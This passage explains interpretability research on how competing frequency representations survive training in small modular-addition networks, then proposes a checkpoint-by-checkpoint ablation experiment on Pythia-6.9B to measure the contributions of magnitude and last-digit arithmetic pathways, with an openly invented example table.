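The task also differs from comparing 36 with 59 because the model has to recall facts about two countries, whereas the numbers are given in the prompt. Models might still go through similar phases as they learn to compare written numbers. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a frequency bias would favour the smaller number. Some fully trained models also choose by position when they compare numbers in scientific notation. Researchers could test for both biases with the same regression.

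### Competition between waves in a toy network

Studies of modular addition can directly follow competing parts inside the network. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around at a fixed number *p*. Such a network can place the numbers on (*p* − 1)/2 circles, each with its own frequency, which gives 29 circles for *p* = 59. The random starting vectors contain a little of every circle, but only three to five circles remain after training.

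The researchers measured the strength of the circle with frequency *k* as

signal(*k*) = ‖ Σₙ exp(−2π*ikn*/*p*) **E**ₙ ‖²

where **E**ₙ is the network's vector for the number *n*. If the vectors vary strongly as a wave with this frequency, the terms reinforce each other and the signal is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel out.

Circles with a stronger initial signal were more likely to survive. The researchers trained 50 networks from each of ten sets of starting vectors and found a correlation of 0.85 between a circle's initial signal and how often it survived. When they manually made one circle's signal much stronger than the rest, that circle survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. Circles that grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive.

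More circles survived when Ding and colleagues made more space for them by increasing the size of the number vectors from 16 to 128. They compare the circles to species that compete for limited resources, but the network also needs several circles together to add accurately. When they removed all but one circle, the network could not add. With two it still made considerable errors, and with three the error fell almost to zero.

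To describe how the circles affect one another, the researchers fitted a set of linear equations:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the signal of circle *i*. A positive *α*ᵢⱼ means circle *i* grows faster when circle *j* is strong, and a negative one means it grows more slowly. The equations fitted the changes in signal closely, but with 29 circles they contain 870 adjustable numbers, so a close fit is not very surprising. A version with most of these numbers set to zero followed the changes comparably well, which is more informative.

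These circles don't show the pattern found in children. A child who stops counting on fingers has already solved many problems that way, but most of these circles start weak and fade, and nothing suggests that the network ever depended on them for its answers. The signal also measures only how strongly a circle is present in the number vectors, not how much the later layers use it. The experiment does show that parts of one mechanism can compete during training and still be needed together at the end. Ding and colleagues caution that extending the analysis to larger, more general models would take considerable further work.

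### Measuring each pathway at every checkpoint

None of these studies measures how much each arithmetic pathway contributes to a language model's answer during training. Lumbantobing and Situngkir's probes show when the correct digit becomes readable, but not which pathway produced it. Nikankin and colleagues did not separate the neurons for size from those for last digits in Pythia-6.9B.

The same model would be a reasonable choice for the missing experiment, because its checkpoints are public and it ends up solving most sums of two numbers below 100. The experiment could run as follows:

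1. Give every checkpoint the same 10,000 sums, including those it gets wrong, so that changes in the results don't come from changes in the set of problems.
2. Search for both pathways again at each checkpoint, because a mechanism can move to different neurons or attention heads. Use half of the sums for the search and the other half for the tests.
3. Check each pathway by copying its activity from another sum. If the ones-digit pathway in 36+59 receives its activity from 12+21, the answer should change from 95 to 93. If the approximate-magnitude pathway does, the answer should change to about 35.
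4. Mean-ablate each pathway alone, then both together, and record how far the logit of the correct answer exceeds the average logit of a fixed set of wrong ones. For 95, these could be 85, 94, 96 and 105.

Call this lead *L*. The contribution of the approximate-magnitude pathway is then the average of what it adds with and without the other pathway:

C(size) = ½ [ (*L*(both) − *L*(digit only)) + (*L*(size only) − *L*(neither)) ]

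The contribution of the ones-digit pathway has the same form. The average matters because one pathway may help more when the other is working. With invented results for two checkpoints, the calculation gives:

| Measure | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with neither pathway | 0 | 0 |
| Lead with size only | 2 | 3 |
| Lead with last digit only | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lead with both | 2.5 | 8 |
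| Contribution of size | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of last digit | 0.5 | 4 |

The size estimate's contribution doubles here, but its share falls from 80% to 50%. The estimate has become more useful, although a chart of shares alone would make it look as if the model were abandoning it. At the late checkpoint, the two pathways together add 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects. A joint feature such as "ends in 95" could cause this difference.

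Researchers should also report the lead over 85 and 105 separately from the lead over 94 and 96, because averaging all four could hide a change in the errors the model makes.

It is also worth tracking the lead with neither pathway during training. If it were large early on and fell as the other contributions grew, the model probably started with another method, such as memorised sums. If the contribution of size also rose first and later declined in points, while that of the last digit kept growing, the pattern would resemble the waves that Siegler described. If both contributions simply rose together, the model would have improved both pathways without replacing either.
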